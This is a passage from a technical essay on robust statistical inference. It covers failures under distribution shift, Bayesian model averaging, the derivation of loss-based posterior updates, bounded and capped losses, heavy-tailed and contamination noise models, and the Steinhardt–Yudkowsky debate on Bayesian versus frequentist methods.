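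One type of shift can dominate an average log-loss. In *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025), one fitted network had a log-loss of 0.08 on sheared images and 2.78 on images reduced to their edges. The log-loss on the edge images was larger than the sum of the network's log-losses on nine other corruptions.

Accuracy can also collapse. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, on four sets of satellite and aerial images, with a simple classifier trained on top of each encoder. Average accuracy was 84% on clean images, 34% under simulated cloud at severity 3 and 15% at severity 5. The 0-1 error therefore rose by 0.69 at severity 5. A rise this large is possible under the total variation limit because the corruption changes every image.

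Some of that loss was unavoidable, because at severity 5 the cloud covers the whole picture and perhaps no classifier could do well. But a good classifier would then assign low confidence to its predictions, and nearly all of these classifiers became more overconfident as the cloud thickened. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not fix this. At severity 3, the calibration error of encoders trained on satellite or aerial images went from 0.400 to 0.403.

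Lehmann and colleagues also found that the best encoder on clean images was often not the best on corrupted ones. They compared accuracy rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the rankings on clean images and on images with cloud at severity 3 was 0.39. For simulated sensor noise, it was 0.05 at severity 3 and −0.13 at severity 5. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 16 encoders, but the correlation fell with severity for all three types of corruption they tried. As in the line example, the best choice depends on the inputs, even when 0-1 error is the criterion.

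### When averaging over the posterior makes things worse

A Bayesian might hope to do better by averaging the predictions of many hypotheses, weighted by posterior probability. Hypotheses that agree on the training data may disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and the average would then be suitably uncertain.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) showed that Bayesian averaging can fail badly when the inputs change. The paper compared the Bayesian average with the MAP solution, the single set of network weights with the highest posterior density. On clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution. On heavily pixelated versions, the average classified 44% of images correctly, compared with 69% for the MAP solution.

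They traced the failure to weights that the training data say nothing about. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with value zero. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weights w attached to those pixels have no effect on any training prediction. If the prior treats w as independent of the other weights, the likelihood factor doesn't involve w and

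posterior(w, other weights) = prior(w) × posterior(other weights).

The posterior for w is the same as the prior. If noise later makes a corner pixel nonzero, each network in the average multiplies that pixel's value by a random draw from the prior and passes the result on. The MAP solution sets w to the prior's peak, which is normally zero, so it ignores the pixel.

Black pixels are the simplest case. Izmailov and colleagues proved a similar result for training inputs that satisfy any exact linear relation, such as two pixels that are always equal. They tested this result by adding noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The MAP solution was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian average was not. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust.

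Unlike the model in the line example, the network model contained at least one hypothesis that handled the shift, the MAP solution. Log-loss isn't the cause either, because the proof uses only the fact that w doesn't affect the training predictions. A loss-based update with a bounded loss would therefore also leave w at its prior.

Deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, largely avoid the problem because each member is approximately a MAP solution. Results also improved considerably with a prior that allows little variation in directions missing from the training data, but the Bayesian average still did worse than the MAP solution on low-contrast images. The experiments used small networks because accurate sampling from the posterior takes a great deal of computation.

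Researchers have continued to look for posteriors that handle distribution shift well. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a prior that depends on the new input as well as the training inputs. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) tests a newer approximation to the posterior on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Deep ensembles performed better than this approximation at every level of corruption, and a single network with temperature scaling also had lower log-loss at every level.

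### One hypothesis or a mixture

Duchi, Marsden and Valiant (2021), in *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning*, give a reason to keep the whole posterior, although the results above might suggest picking one hypothesis. They study a misspecified model with no shift, so that the new cases come from the same distribution as the data. They measure excess loss, which is the expected loss of a prediction minus that of the best single hypothesis in the model.

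Let the true distribution lie within total variation distance γ of some hypothesis in the model. For logistic regression, let M be the largest log-odds the model can give to a label, and assume M is at least 1. Duchi and colleagues prove that any method that must answer with one hypothesis has, in the worst case, an excess log-loss of at least

c × min{√(γM/n), exp(2M/5)/n},

where n is the number of observations and c is a fixed positive constant. A mixture weighted by posterior probabilities has an expected excess of at most

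(5 + o(1)) × d log n / n,

where d is the number of parameters and o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. This follows from a guarantee that holds for arbitrary sequences of data. No method can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor, since the worst-case excess is at least of order d/n even when the model is correct.

The proof of the lower bound constructs two possible data distributions. In each, most of the data comes from the model and a share γ comes from something else. The distributions are so alike that n observations can't reliably distinguish them, yet a hypothesis that does well on one does badly on the other. A learner that must choose a single hypothesis will therefore do badly on one of them, while a mixture can give weight to a good hypothesis for each.

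The penalty is large where a loss is steep but barely curved. The general lower bound is Lin/(4√n), where the "linearity constant" Lin measures how strongly a loss has this property. Logistic log-loss has it for confident mistakes, where the loss is almost a straight line. Squared error has the same curvature everywhere, so in linear regression a single hypothesis can still reach an excess of order 1/n.

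If M is 20 and γ is 0.01, the square-root term applies until n reaches about 44 million, and until then halving the bound takes four times as much data. That doesn't prove that the mixture does better at ordinary sample sizes, because with ten parameters its guarantee becomes the smaller of the two only at nearly three million observations, even if c were as large as 1.

Bounded losses make the choice of a single hypothesis harder in one respect. With log-loss, the lower bound on a single hypothesis's worst-case excess eventually shrinks like 1/n. Duchi and colleagues considered three bounded losses, including (1 − p)²/2, where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. For these, the worst-case excess can't shrink faster than n^(−3/4), however small γ is, as long as it isn't zero. A bounded loss has to level off, so somewhere it is rising with no curvature. The mixture still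 achieves an excess of order d log n / n. Duchi and colleagues omit the full verification for each model as tedious.

They trained a classifier to tell 3s from 8s and replaced 0%, 5% or 20% of the handwritten digits with typed ones. They approximated the mixture by fitting the classifier to ten random subsets of the data and weighting the fits by their likelihood. As the share of typed digits grew, the maximum likelihood fit got worse and the mixture stayed about the same. The setup favoured maximum likelihood, because they used the limit on the parameters that suited it best. But they used at most 200 images in each training set and ran the experiment only ten times.

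The guarantee for mixtures is consistent with the results on pixelated photographs, because it covers only new cases from the same distribution as the data, and Izmailov and colleagues changed the distribution. It also compares the mixture only with the best single hypothesis, which may itself be poor. When one hypothesis is clearly best, the posterior concentrates on it, so the mixture's predictions converge to those of the single best fit, as Duchi and colleagues prove under some smoothness conditions. With enough data from [0, 1], a mixture of straight lines is therefore about as wrong at x = 2 as the single best line.

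## How a bounded loss limits the effect of each data point

A bounded loss limits how much a few bad points can change a comparison between hypotheses, though it can't make a straight line fit a curve. The limit follows from the exponential form of the loss-based update, which weights each hypothesis by prior × exp(−η × total loss). When the loss is an error count instead of log-loss, that form looks arbitrary and needs a separate justification.

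### Why the update is exponential

Bissiri and colleagues assume that some rule turns a prior and a loss into a posterior, and ask what the rule must look like if it meets five conditions:

1. Updating on one observation and then on another gives the same posterior as one update on the sum of their losses.
2. Ruling out some hypotheses before the update gives the same result as ruling them out afterwards.
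3. Raising the loss of some hypotheses, with the others unchanged, lowers their posterior probability.
4. A loss that is the same for every hypothesis leaves the prior as it was.
5. Adding the same constant to every hypothesis's loss changes nothing.

The proof uses the odds between two hypotheses. Let t be their prior odds, and let d be the loss of the first minus the loss of the second. Condition 5 implies that the posterior odds depend on the losses only through d, so they are some function φ(d, t). Condition 4 gives φ(0, t) = t.

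Now add a third hypothesis, and let the three losses be l₁, l₂ and 0. If the odds of the first against the second are t, and those of the second against the third are s, then the odds of the first against the third are ts. Condition 2 allows each pair to be updated without looking at the remaining hypothesis, and the odds must still multiply afterwards:

φ(l₁, ts) = φ(l₁ − l₂, t) × φ(l₂, s).

Setting l₂ = 0 and t = 1 gives φ(l₁, s) = φ(l₁, 1) × s. The update therefore multiplies the odds by a factor f that depends only on the loss difference d. Condition 1 requires f(d + e) = f(d) × f(e), and condition 3 requires f to fall as d rises. The only functions that satisfy both are f(d) = exp(−ηd) with η > 0. Applying this factor to every pair of hypotheses gives the loss-based update.

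The third hypothesis is essential because, with only two, a rule that lowers t − 1/t by d at each update also meets all five conditions. Under that rule, the odds grow roughly in proportion to the lead instead of exponentially. Bissiri and colleagues prove the result for three hypotheses and note that it extends easily to any countable list, while a continuous range needs more work.

They also derive the same formula in a second way, which Bissiri and Walker (2012) had explored earlier in *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence*. The loss-based posterior is the distribution that minimises its expected total loss plus 1/η times its KL divergence from the prior, so it is a compromise between fitting the data and staying near the prior. If the loss for each point lies between 0 and B, keeping the prior unchanged gives an expected total loss of at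 most nB after n points, so the posterior's KL divergence from the prior can't exceed ηnB.

Most of the result follows from Condition 1, which combines two assumptions: the order of the data shouldn't matter, and losses add. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) treats them as separate premises. In *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) derive the same exponential from corresponding conditions for degrees of possibility instead of probabilities. They also consider dropping each premise: without the first, the result can depend on the order of the data, and without the second, the odds between two hypotheses can depend on how well a third one did.

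*Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) drops the first condition to allow a wider choice of posteriors. Some everyday practices also violate it, such as resetting the outlier threshold after each batch, which applies a different standard to early points than to late ones.

The conditions don't determine which loss to use or what η should be. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) adds that the result is an ordinary Bayesian belief only if the loss is log-loss, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on the data.

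### Counting the damage

Let the loss lie between 0 and B. Suppose that on n clean points the better of two hypotheses has a lower loss than its rival by Δ per point, on average. The clean points then add ηnΔ to its log-odds. On a bad point, the worst that can happen is that the better hypothesis has loss B and the rival has loss 0, which subtracts ηB. After k bad points,

log-odds for the better hypothesis ≥ prior log-odds + η(nΔ − kB).

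The harm grows with the number of bad points but not with how extreme they are. If the prior odds are even, the better hypothesis stays ahead as long as

k/n < Δ/B.

For example, suppose one classifier makes 10 errors on 100 clean cases and another makes 30. With 0-1 error, B is 1 and Δ is 0.2. The table uses η = 0.5 and even prior odds. A point is hostile if the better classifier gets it wrong and the other gets it right.

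| Hostile points added | Log-odds for the better classifier | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 1,800 to 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 150 to 1 |
| 20 | 0 | even |
| 25 | −2.5 | 12 to 1 against |

This is the worst case for added points. A bad label doesn't affect the comparison when the two classifiers agree, and coin-toss labels would favour neither on average. But an adversary who can replace points instead of adding them does twice the damage per point. Ten replacements would make the odds even again if each swapped a case that only the better classifier got right for one that only its rival gets right.

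Limiting the effect of each data point also helps protect privacy. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference through β-Divergence One Posterior Sampling* (2023) uses a loss built from a power of the model's density. The loss is bounded if that density is bounded, and replacing one person's record then changes the log posterior density at any θ by at most a fixed amount. A single draw from the posterior can therefore reveal only a limited amount about any one person.

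*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) recounts a result by Kearns and Li, which shows that even a cleverer method can't avoid the threshold altogether. They considered classification problems in which a perfect classifier exists but an adversary controls a share ε of the examples. Under a mild condition on the set of classifiers, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε/(2(1 − ε)), however much data it has. Since ε/(1 − ε) is the ratio of bad points to clean ones, this minimum is half of k/n.

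Given enough data, picking the classifier with the fewest errors guarantees an error rate of at most roughly k/n. The perfect classifier makes at most k errors, so a classifier that is wrong on more than k clean points won't be picked. With 20 bad points for every 100 clean ones, this guarantees an error rate of at most about 20%, while the best possible guarantee is 10%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) gives an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to that minimum, though closing the last of the gap takes considerably more data.

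### Capping log-loss

B is infinite for log-loss, so the guarantee does not limit the effect of even one bad point. Suppose the two classifiers also state their confidence, always 90% for the better one and 70% for its rival. Their total log-losses on the 100 clean cases are 32.5 and 61.1, which puts the better classifier ahead by 28.6 nats. A hostile point at these confidences reduces this lead by 1.95 nats, so it would take 15 of them to reverse the order. But one further case would be enough if the better classifier gave the recorded label a probability of one in four trillion. Logistic regression readily produces such probabilities at extreme inputs.

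The simplest remedy is to cap the loss at a ceiling C:

capped log-loss = min(−log p, C).

For labels, this loss lies between 0 and C, so B = C. The better classifier stays ahead after any 2 bad points when C = 10, and after any 5 bad points when C = 5.

Capping log-loss removes one of its main attractions, its reward for honest probabilities. Once a forecaster's probability for an outcome is below exp(−C), lowering it to zero adds no loss if that outcome occurs. With a cap of C = 10, a forecaster who sees less than about a 1 in 8,100 chance of being wrong minimizes expected loss by claiming certainty. With C = 5, the figure is about 1 in 55. A lower cap therefore tolerates more bad points but also rewards overconfidence over a wider range.

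In the earlier example with two bell curves, a hundred good points put mean 0 ahead of mean 1 by 50 nats, and one point at 60 reversed this. With a ceiling of 10 on the loss, the point at 60 has no effect, because the losses for both means are at the ceiling there. The most harmful value is 4.26, where the loss for mean 0 first reaches the ceiling. A point there adds 3.76 to the log-odds for mean 1, so it would take 14 of them to overturn the result, provided none of the good points is far enough out to reach the ceiling. Past 4.26 the effect shrinks, reaching zero at 5.26, and statisticians call a method with this property redescending.

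An older method clips the likelihood ratio of each point instead of capping the loss under each hypothesis. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) recounts Peter Huber's 1965 proof that, when the data under each of two hypotheses may contain a share of arbitrary contamination, the test with the best worst-case performance clips this ratio at a lower and an upper threshold. For the two bell curves with 5% contamination, the log of the ratio is kept between −0.95 and 0.95 nats, so a point at 60 counts exactly as much as a point at 1.45.

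Clipping also discards some good evidence, reducing the average lead per clean point from 0.5 nats to 0.32, but it lets a typical hundred clean points outweigh 33 bad ones.

Huber's thresholds depend on ε, which is rarely known. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) proposes a test that doesn't need ε and sums a score of 0 or 1 for each data point. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) infers the contamination together with the model and proves that the resulting posterior has a bounded influence function.

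Clipping the change in log-odds between every pair of hypotheses at the same threshold fails once there are three hypotheses. Suppose their means are 0, 1 and 2. A point at 60 raises the log-odds of 1 over 0 and of 2 over 1 by the maximum each. The log-odds of 2 over 0 must then rise by twice the maximum, which the clipping forbids. Condition 2 rules out this pairwise clipping, and capping the loss of each hypothesis separately avoids the problem.

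### Why a power of the likelihood doesn't remove outliers

Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies both Δ and B by that constant, so Δ/B stays the same. Changing η doesn't affect the threshold either. Both changes alter how strongly the posterior favours the leading hypothesis, but not which hypothesis the data favour.

With log-loss, using a learning rate η below 1 means raising the likelihood to the power η, which statisticians call tempering. In the bell-curve example, the hundred good points and the outlier at 60 together give 9.5 nats in favour of mean 1, the wrong hypothesis. A power of 0.1 reduces this to 0.95 nats, so the odds for mean 1 fall from 13,000:1 to 2.6:1. If the prior odds are even, mean 1 stays ahead at every power above zero. Tempering can put the right hypothesis ahead only if the prior already favours it, because a smaller η increases the prior's relative weight.

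Tempering does make the posterior less overconfident. If the model allows any mean, with the same normal prior as before, a power of 0.1 widens the posterior standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.30, so the correct value of 0 is plausible again. But the posterior mean only falls from 0.59 to 0.54, and a large enough outlier could still move it any distance. Tempering would also make the posterior three times as wide if there were no outlier.

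Marusic and colleagues prove that, in large samples, raising every data point's likelihood to the same power changes the spread of the posterior but not its centre. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) shows that this also makes no difference to the predictions in moderate to large samples.

Reducing an outlier's effect requires lowering its weight relative to the other observations. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) describes a proposal that gives each observation its own power and infers the powers together with θ. Marusic and colleagues show that in a normal model, if the powers have a gamma prior (a standard choice for positive quantities), this roughly replaces the squared error in the loss with its logarithm. The new loss is still unbounded, but it flattens enough that a point's influence falls back towards zero as its error grows. With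 both parameters of the gamma prior set to 1, the point at 60 would add 0.03 to the log-odds instead of 59.5. When the data are exponential, however, the method settles on the wrong rate, as the Huber-type update does.

### How many clean points it takes to overcome a prior

If the prior is against the better hypothesis, the data have to make up the difference. Let L be the logarithm of the prior odds against it. Rearranging the earlier inequality, the better hypothesis is sure to be ahead once

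n > (L/η + kB) / Δ.

For the same two classifiers, with Δ = 0.2, B = 1, η = 0.5 and prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against the better one, L is 6.9, and 70 clean points are enough if there are no bad ones. Each bad point adds B/Δ = 5 to the number of clean points needed, so 5 bad points raise it to 95. Prior odds of a million to one would only double the 70, because L is the logarithm of the odds. Seventy clean points are also enough against a thousand rivals if each has the same prior probability as the better classifier and trails it by at least Δ.

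If hostile points keep arriving in a fixed ratio k/n to the clean ones, the requirement becomes n > L / (η(Δ − B × k/n)). With 10 hostile points per 100 clean ones, n must be at least 139. With 19 per 100 it must be at least 1,382, and with 20 per 100 no amount of data is enough.

In these figures, Δ is the lead on the observed points. Someone planning a study knows at best the expected lead, and the observed lead varies around it. If the classifiers have true error rates of 10% and 30% and err independently, 70 clean cases overcome the prior only about half the time. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 120 clean cases.

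A hypothesis can have a total loss of at most nB, so the data can reduce its weight by at most a factor of exp(ηnB). This is useful after a recording error, because no single observation can permanently eliminate a true hypothesis. But hypotheses far from all the data also keep some weight. Marusic and colleagues point out that a flat prior over an unbounded range then has no posterior, because the total weight is infinite.

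A bounded loss also limits the effect of good evidence. Turing's rule about the letters VG started at odds of one in five million, and three messages were enough to make it more likely than not, because each multiplied the odds by 676 (6.5 nats). With log-loss capped at 5, the three messages would have left the odds at about 3 to 2 against the rule. With 0-1 error and η = 0.5, a message can add at most half a nat, so the codebreakers would have needed at least 31 messages to make the rule more likely than not.

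## Noise models that give ordinary Bayesian updates the same limit

An analyst can also limit the effect of each data point without giving up Bayes' rule by including the possibility of bad data in the hypotheses. For classifiers that only output a label, this gives exactly the update that counts errors.

### Flipped labels

Suppose each hypothesis is a classifier that names one of two labels for every input, and the recorded label differs from the named one with probability ε, independently in each case. A classifier that makes k errors in n cases then has likelihood

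εᵏ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = (1 − ε)ⁿ × [ε/(1 − ε)]ᵏ.

The factor (1 − ε)ⁿ is the same for every classifier, so it cancels. What remains equals exp(−ηk), with

η = ln[(1 − ε)/ε].

Ordinary Bayes is therefore the 0-1 update with this learning rate. Each error lowers a classifier's unnormalized log posterior by 2.20 nats if 10% of labels are wrong and by 4.60 if 1% are. Solving for ε gives ε = 1/(1 + exp(η)), so the rate of 0.5 in the earlier examples amounts to assuming that 38% of labels are wrong. As ε approaches zero, η grows without limit, and a single error eliminates a classifier. Changing ε, like any change in η, doesn't affect which classifier leads.

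Many classifiers give a probability instead of a bare label. If p is the probability of a label before any flipping, the recorded label has probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)p,

which is never below ε. The log-loss therefore can't exceed −ln ε, or 4.6 nats for a flip rate of 1%. In the earlier logistic example, one wrong label at x = 60 added 60 to the log-odds for the flatter slope. With 1% flips, both slopes give that label a probability of almost exactly 0.01, so it adds practically nothing.

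Unlike log-loss with a hard cap, this score rewards honest probabilities if labels flip at the assumed rate. If the score assumes 10% flips but the labels are clean, a forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance gets the best expected score by reporting 12.5%, and one who believes the chance is below 10% does so by reporting zero.

If ε is unknown, it needs a prior too. A flat prior from 0 to 1/2 is a simple choice, since allowing rates above 1/2 would give a classifier that is always wrong the same weight as one that is always right. For error rates well below 1/2, averaging the likelihood over ε gives a weight proportional to k!(n − k)!. For the two classifiers with 10 and 30 errors in 100 cases, the log-odds for the better one are 28.2. The amount by which an error lowers the log-weight now depends on how many other errors there are. Out of 100 cases, the first error lowers it by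 4.6 nats, the eleventh by 2.1 and the thirtieth by 0.9, so the data in effect determine the learning rate.

However, the penalty for a single error no longer has a fixed ceiling. If two classifiers have both been right a million times and then only one errs, it falls 13.8 nats behind the other, because a perfect record is strong evidence that flips are rare. This penalty grows only with the logarithm of n. A more serious problem is that some inputs may be harder to label than others. In that case no single ε is right for all of them, and a fixed η can fail badly, as the next section describes.

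### A background distribution for measurements

For measurements on a continuous scale, the corresponding step is to mix every hypothesis with the same broad background distribution b:

(1 − ε) p(x | θ) + ε b(x).

This is the ε-contamination formula with a specific guess, b, in place of the unknown Q. The density is at least ε b(x), so the log-loss is at most −ln[ε b(x)].

If the bell curves have means 0 and 1, ε is 0.01, and the background is spread evenly from −100 to 100, then the background density is 1/200 and the ceiling is ln 20,000, or 9.9 nats. This is close to the ceiling of 10 imposed in the last section. A point at 60 again adds nothing to the log-odds. A point near 4 does the most harm, adding 3.2 nats, so it would take about 16 such points to outweigh the hundred good ones.

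The mixture also gives the probability that a point came from the background. If the mean is 0, that probability is 1% for a point at 3, 27% at 4 and 97% at 5.

The background doesn't have to be accurate, since spreading it over ten times the range raises the ceiling by only 2.3 nats. But it must cover the data. A value of 150 lies outside this background, so its log-loss comes from the bell curves alone and has no ceiling. A background with infinite tails avoids this problem. The ceiling then rises as x moves outwards, but it rises by the same amount for every hypothesis, so the increase cancels when hypotheses are compared.

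### Heavy tails

Another option is to replace the normal distribution with one whose tails fall off more slowly. The usual choice is the Student-t distribution, with density proportional to

[1 + (x − θ)²/ν]^(−(ν+1)/2).

The number ν, called the degrees of freedom, sets how heavy the tails are, with smaller values giving heavier tails. A point x adds

((ν + 1)/2) × ln[(ν + x²) / (ν + (x − 1)²)]

to the log-odds for location 1 against location 0. For large x, x² and (x − 1)² are nearly equal in proportion, so the fraction approaches 1 and its logarithm approaches 0. The log-loss itself still grows without limit, roughly as (ν + 1) ln|x|, but it grows almost equally under both hypotheses. With ν = 4, no point can add more than 1.24 nats, and the point that does so is at about 2.6.

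The table compares the noise models. The Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as exp(−|x − θ|), limits but never removes the influence of a far outlier.

| Noise model | x = 3 | x = 5 | x = 10 | x = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 59.5 |
| Laplace | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Normal with 1% background | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

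*Amount each point adds to the log-odds for location 1 against location 0, in nats.*

*Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression* (2022) traces the study of this effect to de Finetti in 1961, with a formal theory following from Dawid in 1973, Hill in 1974 and O'Hagan in 1979. Hayashi (2020), in *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model*, credits Dawid with showing how a posterior automatically ignores a far outlier when the noise has heavy tails and a known scale.

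If the scale σ is unknown, far outliers still affect the update, because the Student-t density of a far outlier is roughly proportional to σ^ν. With ν = 4, each far outlier favours σ = 2 over σ = 1 by a factor of about 16, however far away it is. It doesn't move the location directly, but it makes the good data look noisier, which is why statisticians call Student-t regression only partially robust. If the tails are heavier still, proportional to 1/(|x| (ln|x|)^λ) for λ above 1, σ cancels in the limit and this effect disappears too.

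Tukey's biweight, a popular loss in robust regression, is constant beyond a threshold. No density can match it, because the tails would stop falling and the total probability would be infinite. Gagnon and Desgagné (2024), in *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers*, show that the difference between this loss and a proper density can matter in practice. They fitted a line to data on how long rats took to cross a box after different numbers of electric shocks. The normal model gave a slope of −0.61, with a 95% interval from −0.85 to −0.38. A loss-based update with Tukey's biweight gave −0.41, with an interval from −0.49 to −0.34, and its line ran through most of the points. The outliers still noticeably affected the fit with the very heavy tails just described. Setting λ to exactly 1, which makes the density improper, removed their effect.

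Ordinary Bayes can also handle this case, since a Student-t model with ν near 1 gave about the same line as the biweight. Gagnon and Desgagné point out that few analysts would have tried it, because the usual recommendation is a ν of about 4. In their second example, which had more inputs, the outliers substantially affected all the Student-t fits.

### Bad model or bad rule?

These noise models support one side of a long dispute, which holds that a fragile update is a sign of a bad model and should be fixed with a better model. Gagnon and Desgagné, citing O'Hagan, blame the normal distribution's tails, which make outliers so improbable that the model can't accommodate them.

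The other side replies that nobody can write down every form of contamination. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* observes that analysts can usually describe clean data far better than outliers, which are by definition unanticipated. Dewaskar and colleagues add that more flexible models are harder to interpret and less efficient, and may still not be flexible enough.

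Steinhardt made a broader version of this argument in a 2014 essay, *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an advocate of Bayesian reasoning, replied in the comments. Steinhardt described methods that are guaranteed to predict almost as well as the best of a given set of predictors, whatever the data. With log-loss, the method is ordinary Bayesian updating, but "for other measurements of error, we get different update strategies". Steinhardt had not worked out the mathematics, but suspected that the difference could matter if the world is partly unpredictable and the chosen measure of error is insensitive to the unpredictable part.

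Yudkowsky answered that Bayesianism is a background theory of knowledge rather than a set of algorithms, and that "when a frequentist algorithm works, there's supposed to be a Bayesian explanation". The flipped-label model partly explains the weighted majority algorithm, which came up later in the thread. The algorithm multiplies each predictor's weight by (1 + a)^(−loss), where a is a constant, and Steinhardt saw no obvious Bayesian reading of it. If the loss is 0-1 error on two labels, this gives the same relative weights as an ordinary Bayesian update with a flip probability of 1/(2 + a), which is 10% when a = 8. But the flip model assumes independent errors, so it doesn't explain why the algorithm's guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the labels.

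Yudkowsky also argued that a Bayesian can detect bad data because even the best hypothesis will score far worse than expected. This check works well for the point at 60. If the mean is 0, the 101 measurements should have a total log-loss of about 143, give or take 7, but the actual total is about 1,943. The check doesn't work for the careless recorder in the first section, because the hypothesis of 0.855 scores as well as expected.

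Yudkowsky and Steinhardt were partly talking about different things, so both can be right. Yudkowsky would reject a theory of knowledge only if it gave wrong answers even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. A reasoner with those advantages would include typing errors and careless recorders among its hypotheses. Steinhardt was concerned with methods people can use, and replied that Bayesian methods tend to be overconfident in a particular model on current problems. In practice, much depends on how good the noise model has to be. A very crude background is enough for a few scattered outliers, but it is much harder to find a noise model for bad data that form a pattern of their own.

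### When a loss-based posterior is a belief

McAlinn and Takanashi give a precise test of whether a loss-based update has a Bayesian explanation. Suppose some likelihood p(x | θ) gives the same posterior as the loss ℓ for every possible x. The two must then be proportional as functions of θ, so

p(x | θ) = a(x) × exp(−η ℓ(θ, x)),

where a(x) doesn't depend on θ. Taking logarithms gives the condition from the last section, that the loss must essentially be log-loss. The demanding part is that probabilities must sum to 1, so one function a(x) has to make the right-hand side sum to 1 for every hypothesis at once.

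0-1 error on two labels meets this condition. For any prediction, one label has loss 0 and the other has loss 1, so the exponentials always sum to 1 + exp(−η). Dividing by that sum gives the flipped-label model. Updating on error counts with a fixed η therefore leads to the same beliefs as assuming that every label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(η)), whatever the input.

These are ordinary beliefs, but not necessarily about the original hypotheses. In the coin example, the error count with η = 1 favoured coin A by 2.7 to 1. A Bayesian would get the same odds by giving A a 0.73 chance of heads and B a 0.27 chance, instead of the stated 0.9 and 0.4. The update keeps the side that each hypothesis favours but gives that side a probability of 0.73 under both hypotheses.

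Some other error counts fail the test. Suppose there are three labels, and a classifier may name several and is wrong only if the recorded label isn't one it named. If one classifier names "cat" and another names "cat or dog", the second has a larger sum because it has loss 0 on one more label. No a(x) can make both sums equal 1, so no noise model corresponds to this loss.

McAlinn and Takanashi call the result in such cases a decision posterior. Its weights describe a randomised rule for choosing a classifier, and its prior is a default to stay close to rather than a belief. It can still be a sensible way to choose, but some familiar Bayesian calculations no longer mean anything, such as comparing whole models by the constant that normalises the posterior. Assigning a loss of 1 to each error gives the same posterior as assigning a loss of −1 to each correct answer, but with η = 0.5 and 100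 cases, the constant changes by a factor of 5 × 10²¹. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing such models by how well they predict new data.

### Inferring the contamination along with the model

Several methods use the data to estimate which points are bad, or how many, without a full model of the bad ones. One of these is the method from the last section, in which Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei (2017) raise each observation's likelihood to its own power. Lowering a point's power reduces the penalty for fitting it badly, but the prior penalizes moving powers away from 1, so a lower power gives a net gain only for points that fit very badly.

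In one simulation of 100 network waiting times, three quarters came from a distribution with an average of 5, and the rest came from network failures with an average of 50. The ordinary posterior was narrow and centred on 18, while the reweighted posterior was centred on 5. In another simulation, family history strongly predicted colour blindness in men but hardly at all in women, and the model had no variable for sex. The reweighted estimate stayed near the correct slope for men even when 40% of the people were women. The estimate is robust if men are the group of interest, but it is wrong for women.

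Reweighting also can't supply missing information. In a regression of lung cancer risk on tobacco use and obesity, it reduced the average error in the tobacco coefficient from 30.8 to 16.3 when the model lacked a squared term for obesity. When the model left out obesity entirely, the error was 0.58 without reweighting and 0.60 with it. On a million real film ratings, the method improved predictions for held-out users, but it also gave low weight to some enthusiasts who watched films of every genre, whose data were genuine but didn't fit the model.

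Dewaskar and colleagues instead limit how far the weights can move. Their method shifts up to a share ε of the total weight from points that the current fit explains badly to points that it explains well, refits the model by weighted maximum likelihood, and repeats. They choose the ε beyond which further reweighting improves the fit only slightly. They measure how far the weights move by total variation distance, and prove that, in large samples, the method approximately maximises the probability that clean data from the model would lie within distance ε of the observed data. Earlier work by Miller and Dunson used KL divergence as the distance, with an exponential prior on its size, and arrived at approximately the likelihood raised to a power below 1, which doesn't remove outliers, as the last section showed.

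*Generalised Robust Bayes* (July 2026) produces a joint posterior for the model's parameters and the contamination fraction. It raises the model's density at each data point to a power and averages the results. If 20% of the points lie where the density is nearly zero, the average is about 80% of the value expected for data drawn from the model, so the estimated contamination is about 20%. This requires the bad points to be improbable under the model, and the estimate is too low if they overlap with the good ones.

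The main regression test used 1,000 training points and added 6 standard deviations to the outcomes of a random share of them. With 40% contamination, the typical prediction error on clean data was 2.60 for ordinary Bayes with normal noise and 2.32 for a Student-t model with ν = 4. The new method's error stayed near 1, the level of the noise, and its average contamination estimate was 39.9%. The Student-t model probably did badly because the contaminated points formed a second line parallel to the first, which heavy tails don't describe. On clean data, however, the new method estimated 3.5% contamination in the regression test and 6.1% in a test without regression.

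The method can also rank suspicious observations by how often they are flagged across posterior draws. According to the paper, this frequency isn't the probability that an observation is contaminated, because the method doesn't model how bad data arise.

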